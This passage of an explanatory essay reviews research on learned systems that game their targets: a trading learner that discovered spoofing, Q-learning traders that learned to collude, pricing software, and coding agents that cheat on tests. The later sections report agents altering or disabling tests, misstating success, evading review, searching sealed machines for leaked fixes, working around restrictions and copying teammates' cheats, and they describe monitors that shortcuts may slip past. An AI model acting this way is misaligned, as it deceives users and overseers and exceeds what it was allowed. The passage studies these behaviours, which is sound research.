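The learner with all the actions learned to spoof, although spoofing was not part of its reward. It made more money on average than the hand-written spoofer, despite occasional enormous losses, which Byrd thinks happened when other traders accepted its decoy orders. However, Byrd had already checked that spoofing was profitable in this market, and the learner had the same actions as the hand-written spoofer. The experiment is good evidence that a profit-maximising learner will find spoofing when it is available and lucrative, but weaker evidence about real exchanges, where other traders may be harder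 to fool.

To discourage spoofing, Byrd multiplied the reward for each profitable sale by $1 - \Theta$, where $\Theta$ is the detector's score for the learner's recent actions. A \$100 profit with a score of 0.9 would count as \$10. The average detector score fell from 0.755 to 0.072, and profit fell by about two thirds. Byrd got similar results without changing the reward, by using the detector to make suspicious actions less likely.

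Byrd concludes that the shaped learner stayed profitable without spoofing. It still made nearly 40 times as much as the honest program, and the order-book traders lost almost 50 times as much to it as to the restricted learner. The detector had learned from the sequences of a single hand-written program, so the shaped learner may have found either a legitimate strategy that uses patient orders or a kind of manipulation that the detector missed, much as the feeding robot exploited the mistakes of its reward model. Byrd counts a high detector score as spoofing, and acknowledges that the method can inhibit only what the detector recognises.

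One way to find out would be to retrain the learner in a market where the other traders cannot see its unfilled orders. If it still made \$20,000, deception would not explain the profit. If its profit fell to a few hundred dollars, the money had probably come from influencing the other traders. The same change would test whether training selected the first learner's decoy orders for their effect on other traders. Byrd's restricted learner comes close to this test, but Byrd removed the actions themselves instead of hiding them from the other traders.

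A firm whose program discovered spoofing by itself might not have broken American law. The law on spoofing refers to intent, and Byrd notes that the regulator's guidance excludes merely reckless trading.

### Two traders who hold back

A program can also profit by competing less. Suppose two traders know that the \$100 share is worth \$101, and each order raises the price for both. If they compete, each buys about 333 shares and earns \$111. If they each bought only 250, each would earn \$125. But either could then earn \$141 by buying 375 shares, leaving the other with \$94. People in this position usually need an agreement to hold back, and such agreements are often illegal.

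Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied whether learning algorithms would hold back without an agreement. In their simulated market, two informed traders know the value $v$ of an asset and place orders $x_1$ and $x_2$. Noise traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, place a random order $u$. There are also investors who ignore news about the asset and simply buy more when it is cheaper than usual. A market maker, the dealer who sets the price, sees only the total order from the informed and noise traders. The price is roughly

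$$p = \bar v + \lambda\,(x_1 + x_2 + u),$$

where $\bar v$ is the asset's average value and $\lambda$ measures how far each unit ordered moves the price. Informed trader $i$ earns $(v - p)\,x_i$.

Each informed trader is a Q-learning program with a table of estimates $Q(s,x)$, one for every order $x$ in every situation $s$. The situation consists of the asset's current value, its previous value and its previous price. After each trade, the program changes one entry in the table:

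$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,x) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{x'} Q(s',x')\right].$$

Here $r$ is the profit the program has just made, $s'$ is the next situation, the learning rate $\alpha$ is the weight on the latest experience, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The program usually chooses the order with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less often as training goes on. It cannot communicate with the other program and has no information about whom it is trading against.

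Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each kind of market. They continued each one until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods. They then measured collusion with the index

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi_C - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N},$$

where $\pi_C$ is the profit the programs made, $\pi_N$ is the profit from ordinary competition and $\pi_M$ is the profit of a perfect cartel. When there was little noise trading and many investors ignored the news, the index was about 0.75. This sounds dramatic, but profits were only about 10% higher than under competition, because in a market like this even a perfect cartel of two earns just 12.5% more (\$125 instead of \$111 in the example). Other investors bore the cost, and prices also became less informative about what the asset was worth.

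### Holding back because rivals retaliate

In a quiet market, the last price is a fairly good guide to how much the informed traders bought or sold. The programs learned to place cautious orders after a moderate price move and aggressive ones after a large move, which economists call a price-trigger strategy. If one program trades too much, it moves the price too far, and both programs then trade aggressively and earn less for a while.

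The example with two traders shows why this can deter a trader from buying more. Buying 375 shares instead of 250 earns an extra \$15.60 once, but each period of competition afterwards costs the trader \$13.90. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Dou and colleagues used, one such period has a present cost of \$13.20, so buying more is still profitable. Two periods have a present cost of \$25.70, which makes it unprofitable. In the simulations, the retaliation also lasted about two periods, though it was much weaker in the second.

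The programs arrived at this behavior without reasoning about each other. Early in training, when most orders were random, aggressive trading earned the most, so both programs adopted it. They then reduced each other's profits, and their estimates of the value of aggressive orders fell. Eventually, cautious orders had the higher estimates after a moderate price move. Since two cautious traders produce another moderate move, the same situation kept recurring and the estimates for cautious orders kept rising. After a large move, aggressive orders still had the higher estimates.

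Dou and colleagues tested the finished programs by adding a surprise noise order, which moved the price even though neither program had traded more aggressively. A tiny order had no effect on average, but orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% of a normal informed order all triggered retaliation of roughly the same strength. The programs were evidently responding to the price, whatever had moved it. Viewed alone, the finished strategy resembles a classifier's fixed response to a cue. But unlike the X-ray classifier, these programs influence the cue, and training shaped their response to it through the profits that followed.

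### Holding back because of bad luck

In a noisy market, the last price is a poor indicator of what the other program did, so retaliation cannot work. The programs still earned more than they would have by competing. Dou and colleagues attribute this to a bias in how the programs learn.

A market with a single situation is enough to illustrate the bias. Suppose a program counts only immediate profit and its rival is cautious. Trading aggressively earns 10 on average and trading cautiously earns 8, and the program's estimates are correct. Then a large noise order happens to move the price against it, and an aggressive trade loses 20. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is

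$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-20) = 7.$$

The estimate of 7 is below 8, so the program switches to cautious trading. Aggressive trading is still worth 10 on average, but the estimate can change only if the program tries aggressive trading again. Bringing the estimate back above 8 would take four typical results in a row, and the program hardly ever experiments late in training.

An overestimate caused by good luck tends to correct itself. If the aggressive trade had earned 40, the estimate would have risen to 13. The program would have kept trading aggressively, and ordinary results averaging 10 would have pulled the estimate back down. Underestimates can last, and they affect aggressive orders most because a larger order gains or loses more from the same random price move.

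A program that stops trading aggressively when that is the better action lowers its own profit but raises the other program's. If both would earn 6 by trading aggressively, two programs with the same bias against it earn 8 each. They profit as a cartel would, although neither has learned anything about how the other responds.

A lower learning rate makes this mistake less likely. At 0.01, the loss of 20 would have reduced the estimate only to 9.7. An earlier version of the paper by Dou and colleagues reports that higher learning rates increase the profits from this bias. But their standard learning rate was already 0.01, and the bias still appeared in very noisy markets, where there are many chances for a run of bad luck.

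### Why profit cannot reveal the cause

When many investors ignored the news, each program earned about 54 units per period in both the quiet market and the noisy one. An auditor with only the accounts would see the same excess profit in both and could not tell whether the threat of retaliation or a mistaken estimate caused it.

Dou and colleagues distinguished the two by forcing one program to trade more aggressively for a single period. In both markets, it made extra money at the other program's expense. In the quiet market, both programs traded aggressively in the next period and both lost money. In the noisy market, the other program did not react, and the first immediately returned to its cautious orders.

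Two changes to training support this explanation. When the researchers removed the last price from what the programs could observe in the quiet market, the programs did not learn to retaliate and the collusion index fell to zero. Raising the discount factor, which gives more weight to future profit, increased collusion in the quiet market but had little effect in the noisy one. That makes sense if programs in the noisy market avoided aggressive trades because of past losses and not because of what a rival would do next.

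To stop this, a regulator would need to know which process was at work. Limiting a program's memory may prevent retaliation, but Dou and colleagues warn that this can make the learning bias worse. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025), a post about a *Quanta* article, describes research in which a large class of simple pricing strategies can settle on high prices. Checking programs for threats is therefore not enough to guarantee competition.

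### Is it collusion?

The columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion", which he counts 322 times, including variants, in the paper by Dou and colleagues. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), he writes that to collude is to have a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing. The paper's abstract, however, rules out any "agreement, communication, or intent".

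Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour and set aside intent, which legal definitions emphasise. Under their definition, traders collude if they earn more than they would under competition and if each could gain in the short term by deviating, at the others' expense. Both kinds of restraint meet this definition. They concede that the learning bias might not count as collusion in the terminology of Calvano and colleagues, whose earlier work on pricing algorithms they build on.

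Brown is right about ordinary usage, and the word encourages readers to imagine two programs with a plan. "Punishment", the usual term for the retaliation, has the same drawback. But his objection does not affect the experimental results. In the quiet market, the behaviour disappeared when the programs could no longer observe the last price. A definition that covers both retaliation and bad luck is useful for measuring harm to other investors. It is less useful for deciding whether training selected a behaviour for its influence on rivals, because the answer for retaliation differs from the answer for bad luck.

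### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from real markets comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied these stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Stations do not announce that they use the software, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly from the summer of 2017, according to an article of the same title by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023).

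Stations that expected higher margins might have been more likely to buy the software, which would make it look more effective than it was. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software elsewhere. They estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. The increase occurred only at stations with local competitors. If the software had only helped stations judge their customers better, stations without rivals should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did.

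Clark and Ershov also report that when all the stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but not a price rise. Fast matching can keep prices high, and it requires no learning because a programmer could write the rule in a few lines. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning €100 each. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and wins 500 litres from the other, it earns €120. If the other matches the cut within minutes, no customers move and both earn €80, so neither has a reason to cut.

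The study is therefore strong evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but it does not establish how. The software's makers say that it learns from results and that most customers let it run without intervention, but they disclose little about how it works. Researchers also could not tell whether rival stations used the same product. If they did, the supplier might have coordinated prices, deliberately or not. American tenants accused RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, of similar coordination in more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023. In such a case, people may be using the software to pursue profit, regardless of what it has learned.

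### What is missing for trading

Nobody has publicly documented a trading algorithm in real use that learned on its own to spoof or collude. The industry does use reinforcement learning, though. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses it, and Dou and colleagues say that leading hedge funds are increasingly adopting AI for trading. They also cite a remark by Gary Gensler, a former SEC chair, that high-frequency trading machines already cooperate without human input, but the remark is general and doesn't identify a case that others can examine.

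The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it does not happen, because outsiders would struggle to detect it. Public market data are anonymous, as Byrd points out, so nobody can use them to follow one trader's sequence of orders. An exchange or regulator that can identify traders could look for decoy orders. To recognise retaliation, it would also have to find occasions when one firm traded more aggressively for an unrelated reason, such as a software fault, and check how its rivals responded.

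| System | Do the outputs influence profit? | Did training select the behaviour for that influence? | Does the running system adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price forecaster fitted to past prices | Only if someone trades on the forecasts | No | No |
| Byrd's spoofing learner | Yes | Probably | Not tested |
| Programs that retaliate in a quiet market | Yes | Yes | They follow a learned response to the last price |
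| Programs that hold back in a noisy market | Yes | Not the extra caution | They do not react to a rival's change |
| German pricing software | Yes | Unknown | It responds to rivals, but nobody outside knows how |

The programs that retaliate come closest to active pursuit of a proxy, since programs trained without the last price neither retaliated nor earned the extra profit. The training process meets the causal definition of an agent, but a finished table of estimates does not. If someone froze the table and replaced the rival with one that never retaliated, the program would still place cautious orders after moderate price moves, even though aggressive orders would now be more profitable.

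Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated scenarios before firms use them, and flag any that retaliate against price cuts. This test would catch the programs from the quiet market but miss those from the noisy market, which do not retaliate but would keep competition just as weak. To catch them, the authority would also have to compare each program's orders with the most profitable ones available and ask why the program had stopped using those.

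## Coding agents that pass the test without doing the task

After training, the trading programs could only look up their next order in a fixed table. A coding agent's weights usually stay fixed during a job too, but it reads the result of each step before choosing the next. It also leaves a written record of what it did, which outsiders seldom get from a recommender or a trading firm.

The software that turns a language model into an agent is called the harness. As Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?*, it carries out the model's requests to read a file, edit it or run a command. The harness keeps a history $H$ that begins with the task. At step $t$ the model returns a response $r_t$, the harness does what the response asks and gets an output $o_t$, and both join the history:

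$$r_t = \text{LLM}(H_t), \qquad H_{t+1} = H_t + r_t + o_t.$$

The plus signs mean that new text goes on the end. The loop stops when a response contains no request. Suppose a user wants a function that counts the vowels in a word. The agent writes one, runs the tests, finds that capital letters give the wrong count, corrects the code and runs the tests again. The model could correct the code because $H$ now included the failed test's output.

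### Tests as reward and as target

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describes how it makes training tasks for coding agents. The team takes a software project in which a reported bug has been fixed, restores the code to its state before the fix, and gives the agent the bug report. The tests must fail on the buggy version and pass on the fixed one. The agent earns its reward if they pass when it finishes, whether it worked out the fix or copied it.

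Passing the tests is often still a coding agent's target after training, because users ask for it and the agent can usually run the tests any number of times.

An agent can cheat by altering the tests, by writing code that gives the expected answers only for the tested inputs, or by finding a solution that someone left accessible. The Qwen team measured how often this happens when a model is trained with a plain reward for passing tests. On three sets of programming tasks, the model passed in 68.8% of attempts on average. In 28.6% of all attempts, it passed but an automatic monitor flagged a likely shortcut, and in 40.2% it passed without being flagged.

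The team then used the monitor to lower the reward for flagged behaviour during training. Shortcut passes fell to 0.6% and clean passes rose to 60.5%. The overall pass rate dropped to 61.1%, so anyone who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model that cheated. The team used the same monitor to train the model and to produce these figures, so the model may also have moved to shortcuts that the monitor does not recognise. The team expects this as models improve, and keeps adding new patterns to the list.

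### Evidence from real use

Zhang, of the research organisation Transluce, looked for misbehaviour in 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff and systems. Zhang used a language model to check each transcript against a detailed rubric. A case counted as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight into a product.

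The agent seriously misstated its success in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. The combined rate is about 1.1%, so the "around 2%" in Zhang's summary describes the public sessions better than the whole sample. The agent evaded review without the user's permission in 1.9% of the public sessions and 0.0% of Transluce's. The two collections may differ in users, tasks and models, and Zhang warns against comparing models because each one handled a different, non-random share of the work.

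Misstating success is also broader than cheating on tests, since an agent can call unfinished work complete without touching a test. But some of the sessions do include cheating on tests. In a few, the agent reasoned that it should not disable tests and then disabled them.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex. The company's changes to training ranged from pre-training data to the grading used in reinforcement learning.

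In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, the models had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In an account of separate cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of such severe misalignment. It is now fixing or removing training environments that encourage misbehaviour, and has added a test in which the task has no permitted solution.

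An agent that works around a restriction may well be adapting at run time. The incidents don't establish this, because nobody repeated the jobs with the restriction lifted or the goal changed. They also don't show how often agents work around restrictions.

### Searching for an answer that is not there

Researchers have known for some time that capable models cheat in experiments. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that models had found leaked solutions and copied a grader's answers, according to Gui. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked.

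Gui tested what agents do when no leaked answer exists. Each of nine models ran three times on each of 20 repair tasks from three large software projects, for 540 runs in all. The agents could read files and propose a repair but not change anything. Gui blocked the network and removed all later versions of the code from each project's history, since those would have contained the real repair.

Eight of the nine models searched for the answer anyway. They usually began with an honest attempt and, when it stalled, searched the project's history for a later fix, then parts of the storage that programmers rarely open, and finally the rest of the machine. They rarely searched on easy tasks. The ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, made only one suspicious search, in a task where the same search is a normal part of the fix. Gui did not test OpenAI's GPT models, which were incompatible with the harness.

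These are only attempts, since no search could succeed. Gui counts any deliberate search for the later fix as cheating, but a programmer with a real bug to fix might reasonably check whether someone had already fixed it, and Gui doesn't describe any instruction against looking. Searching the whole machine for hidden tests is harder to excuse.

### Do the newest models cheat less?

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported in TechRadar in December that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. The finding comes from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, published by the AI safety company Gray Swan. The tracker's cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and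 Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下* (何, 2026), gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that did 1,000 such jobs a day would still cheat about eight times a day. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using, which is at least careless but has little to do with passing a test.

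Showing that models are improving requires comparing versions within a model family, not just models from different companies. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) tested 44 versions of six model families on 20 simple programming tasks, each under three conditions. Every task had five tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions, so a solution that followed the instructions could not pass them all. Across all versions, agents cheated in 64% of attempts, but in several families the rate fell sharply during 2026.

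| Family | An earlier version from 2026 | Newest version tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 5: 80% | Haiku 5.5: 0% |
| GPT | GPT-5.6 Sol: 97% | GPT-6.1 Sol: 0% |
| Gemini | 3.6 Flash: 100% | 4 Argon: 13% |
| Qwen | 3.7 Plus: 68% | 3.8 Max: 17% |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro: 67% | V4.1 Flash: 43% |
| Kimi | K3: 95% | K3.1 Pro: 90% |

Each version made 60 attempts, and a score of 0 out of 60 is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 5%. In 99% of the attempts with a cheat, the code also passed the four tests that agreed with the instructions, so lack of skill does not explain the cheating. Ozer and colleagues cannot tell why the rates fell. Developers may have removed a general tendency to cheat, or they may have trained their models on tasks with contradictory tests, which researchers have used publicly since 2025.

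The same model can look honest in one experiment and dishonest in another. Claude Opus 4.8, which did not search for answers in Gui's tasks, cheated in 70% of its attempts here. Its final reports mentioned the contradiction 77% of the time, so in at least 47% of attempts it both made the faulty test pass and told the user about the problem. That disclosure is hard to reconcile with an intent to deceive. The instructions said the work would be accepted only if all the tests passed, and an agent could have concluded that this was what the user really wanted.

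### Copying a teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used similar problems with a much plainer rule. The instructions told agents not to change the tests or tailor code to particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Most of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

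In teams, the agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, which marked those that passed the visible tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. What an agent saw depended on what its teammates had done, so a problem that was especially likely to lead to cheating could have produced both the first cheat and the later ones. Vaid therefore planted cheats in some records and not in others. One planted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1.

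Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Other Claude models may behave differently. As Vaid points out, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Cheating may also spread less readily when agents have to tell each other about it. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), a planted teammate described its cheat in messages. Most of the ordinary agents read them, but only 9 of 140 teams had an ordinary agent that posted anything. The researchers found no clear evidence that cheating passed between the ordinary agents, who had few posts from each other to learn from.

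### Habit, score or reward

Gui concludes that the searching is a "learned shortcut" acquired in training environments that leaked the answer, rather than a sign of intelligence. This is plausible, since models from different companies used similar sequences of commands, but Gui did not examine how any of them were trained, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that this kind of cheating does not show that models seek reward. A model that seeks reward would choose actions because they produce reward, and might interfere with the reward signal if it could. People have mostly observed models meeting the stated conditions of a task in ways that nobody intended. Even a model that writes about getting a higher reward may have some other motive. But Turner thinks reward seeking has become more likely than it seemed in 2022, because language models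 read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins.

Others hold that models pursue success as the task measures it. On this view, a coding agent tries to make the tests pass, finding new ways to do so if necessary, but is not trying to raise the score its trainers recorded. Turner's argument is compatible with this view and with Gui's. It conflicts only with the claim that models act on what they think a grader will reward.

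| Explanation | If someone closes the route | If no score is visible | If the user forbids the cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned habit | Tries the routes it learned, then stops | Cheats on jobs that resemble its training | Obeys only if training covered such bans |
| Pursuit of the score | Looks for another way to pass, including unfamiliar ones | Has little reason to cheat | Cheats if the pass will still count |
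| Reward seeking | Looks for another way to satisfy the grader it expects | Guesses what a hidden grader would reward | Obeys if it expects the grader to punish disobedience |

### When someone closes the route

Gui's agents kept trying after a failure. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash guessed that it was working on a benchmark and that the fix might still be stored somewhere in the project. It searched the history, then the network, then the rest of the machine, found nothing, and wrote "Let me settle on the plan." A single fixed response would not have produced this series of searches.

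Gui's agents might have been following a learned routine. If training environments leaked answers in several places, a model could learn to check those places one after another, which would look like a search for any way to pass. But agents pursuing the score would behave the same way, since they could not have known in advance that the search was hopeless. An investigator could distinguish the two explanations by credibly telling half the agents that nothing is left to find, or by leaving a kind of leak that no training environment contained.

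Figures from the Qwen team slightly favor the view that the searching is a habit. The team had removed later repairs from the history of its training tasks, yet its model still searched the history in 21% of attempts. Those attempts passed the tests 56.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall, so searching wasn't helping. The gap could be because hard tasks probably prompt more searching and also produce more failures. But searching that continues through training without any benefit is what we would expect from a habit that training has not yet removed.

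### When no score is visible

Nobody seems to have removed every sign of a score, but Vaid came close by changing one sentence. Of 68 agents working alone with instructions stating that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests, 30 cheated. In a team with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated, although the faulty test was still there. Teamwork cannot explain the difference, because lone agents without the sentence also rarely cheated.

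This favours pursuit of the score over habit, since a habit triggered by a failing test should not depend on what passing is worth. It resembles the earlier proposal to tell an agent whether missing tests count against it. Vaid prefers another explanation, that the sentence works as permission. An agent that reads that passing code is accepted may infer that nobody minds how the code passes. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model small enough to examine, seeing an accepted cheat moved the internal activations about halfway towards the pattern produced by being told outright that cheating was allowed.

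Another of Vaid's experiments fits neither explanation well. The record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. An agent that wants its work accepted and one that was waiting for permission should both then avoid the cheat, but copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Many agents were probably reusing the only example they had of code that passed the faulty test.

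In Gui's experiment, agents searched for answers even though the tests were hidden and no score was shown. This is evidence against the idea that agents cheat only to raise a score they can see. The result is consistent with habit, but also with a model guessing about a hidden grader, as the DeepSeek model did when it reasoned about benchmarks.

### When the user forbids it

Every agent in Vaid's experiments had the same rule against cheating, so the rule cannot explain why the share of agents that cheated ranged from almost none to almost all. How well the rule worked depended on what else the agent had read. When an honest teammate sent a warning that named the faulty test and repeated the rule, cheating fell from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. The warning worked much less well once the record had marked a cheat as accepted. Gui cites audits of other agents in which naming the forbidden methods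 also reduced cheating.

Ozer and colleagues forbade agents to change the test file but did not separately ban code tailored to the faulty test. Agents changed the file in only 8 attempts and wrote tailored code in 1,692. They seem to have adapted to the ban at run time by tailoring their code instead. The researchers would need to run the same tasks without the ban to confirm this, because the models may prefer to tailor their code regardless of the instructions.

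In the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, strictly forbidding cheating during training made sabotage and other wider misbehaviour worse, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

### Learning what the tests will accept

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied what a model learns before it starts to cheat. They trained an open model with 14 billion weights on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses. Let $R(x,a)$ be the share of these tests that solution $a$ to problem $x$ passes, and $R^*(x,a)$ the share of a complete set that it passes. The researchers treated a solution as a cheat if, roughly,

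$$R(x,a) \ge 0.8 \quad\text{and}\quad R^*(x,a) < 0.1.$$

Only $R$ affected the reward. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12 as cheating became dominant.

At intervals during training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The model first got better at judging correctness, then at predicting what the tests would accept, and then at explaining how to exploit the difference. All three abilities improved before cheating became common, and among versions of the model that still cheated little, high scores on these questions predicted later cheating. Beigi and colleagues call this combination of abilities proxy internalization. On one problem, an early version wrote an honest solution, a later one cheated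 and described the cheat as correct, and a still later one wrote "This is not solving the problem" but submitted its solution anyway.

The X-ray studies found nothing similar. This model could distinguish a correct answer from one that would merely be accepted. That distinction contributed to its behavior, since suppressing the related activations reduced cheating and left most of its programming ability intact.

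When the researchers fixed some of the weaknesses, the model switched to exploiting those that still earned reward. When they rewarded it for correct solutions instead, it mostly stopped cheating, but it could still explain how to exploit the incomplete tests, and it quickly resumed cheating once they brought those tests back. These results are good evidence that training selected the cheats for their effect on the score. They are weaker evidence that the model adapts at run time, because the reward changed during training, which could have taught the model the new cheat. The model's ability to exploit the tests also doesn't show that exploiting them is its goal. Beigi and colleagues point out that a model can use its knowledge of the tests to write code that satisfies both the tests and the user.

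### Beliefs about the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested directly for reward seeking, which they define as acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain programming style, $f$, while the developer's leaders prefer the opposite. The other read the reverse. With $G$ for the grader's preference, $D$ for the developer's and $\neg f$ for the opposite style, the measure is

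$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where each rate is the share of outputs in style $f$. Suppose the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is then 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its developer would have a negative gap, and one that had merely picked up a style from its reading would have a gap near zero, because both copies had read about both styles.

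The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that left out safety training. The gap widened as reinforcement learning went on, while gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small. The late version's honesty also depended much more on the grader. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish, and whether it kept the promise varied with what it had read about rewards.

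This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce reward seeking, and it weakens any claim that cheating models are only ever repeating habits. It does not refute Turner's main point about what cheating shows. Højmark and colleagues agree that cheating and reward seeking do not imply each other, since a model may skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit and a reward seeker may behave well. They also found that the two tend to go together. The gap was 86 points in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat, compared with 33 in the original model.

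The paper's introduction mentions both the agent that ran past the coin and the pneumonia classifier as cases of right outputs for wrong reasons. The comparison introduces the problem, but the argument doesn't depend on the classifier. The evidence comes from changing what a model believes about its grader, an experiment that would make no sense for a network that only labels X-rays.

Reward seeking would make the falling rates of cheating harder to interpret. A reward-seeking model will behave honestly as long as it expects graders to punish cheating. GPT-6.1 Sol's clean record could come from such an expectation, a real preference for honest work, or a narrow habit of reporting contradictory tests, and 60 attempts at one kind of task are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

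### Three answers for coding agents

A coding agent's outputs clearly influence the proxy, since an edit to the code or the tests can change the next test result.

In experiments by Beigi and colleagues and by the Qwen team, training selected cheats for their effect on the reward. Both groups knew what their rewards were and could change them. The evidence for released models is indirect. Anthropic is removing training environments that encouraged misbehaviour, which implies that some of its training rewarded it, but nobody outside the companies can tell which reward led a model to delete a particular test.

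The third question, about run-time adaptation, can be answered better for coding agents than for recommenders, which often keep training while in use, or for pricing software, which outsiders cannot rerun with one condition changed. Vaid could take a released model with fixed weights, change a sentence and count what hundreds of fresh copies did. The model's behaviour changed greatly with what it read about acceptance, so it was doing more than giving a fixed response to a failing test. Højmark and colleagues saw something similar in a late version of o3 without retraining it. When they asked for a random odd number and left a stray note in view about a grader that rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

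Most of this adaptation is still modest. Tailoring code to a test and looking for a leaked answer are old tricks that models could have encountered in training or in text, so the experiments are stronger evidence that agents choose among familiar cheats than that they invent new ones. The argument by Bengio and colleagues, however, requires that a system pursue a proxy by means it never rehearsed.

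The pursuit also largely ended with the conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of Vaid's agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. Of the fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

Users had also asked these agents to make the code work, and the cheats stayed close to that request. Some of Gui's agents probed the limits of their sealed environment, but in the two runs Gui describes in detail, they gave up when the probes failed and did the work honestly. Ozer and colleagues told some agents that they would be shut down and replaced if they failed. Those agents cheated in 61% of attempts, compared with 65% for agents under no pressure. This result doesn't support the idea that the agents cheated to protect themselves, although many versions already cheated nearly always or never,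 so a threat could do little to change how often they cheated. None of these experiments put an agent in a situation where a developer was about to repair the tests and the agent could prevent it.
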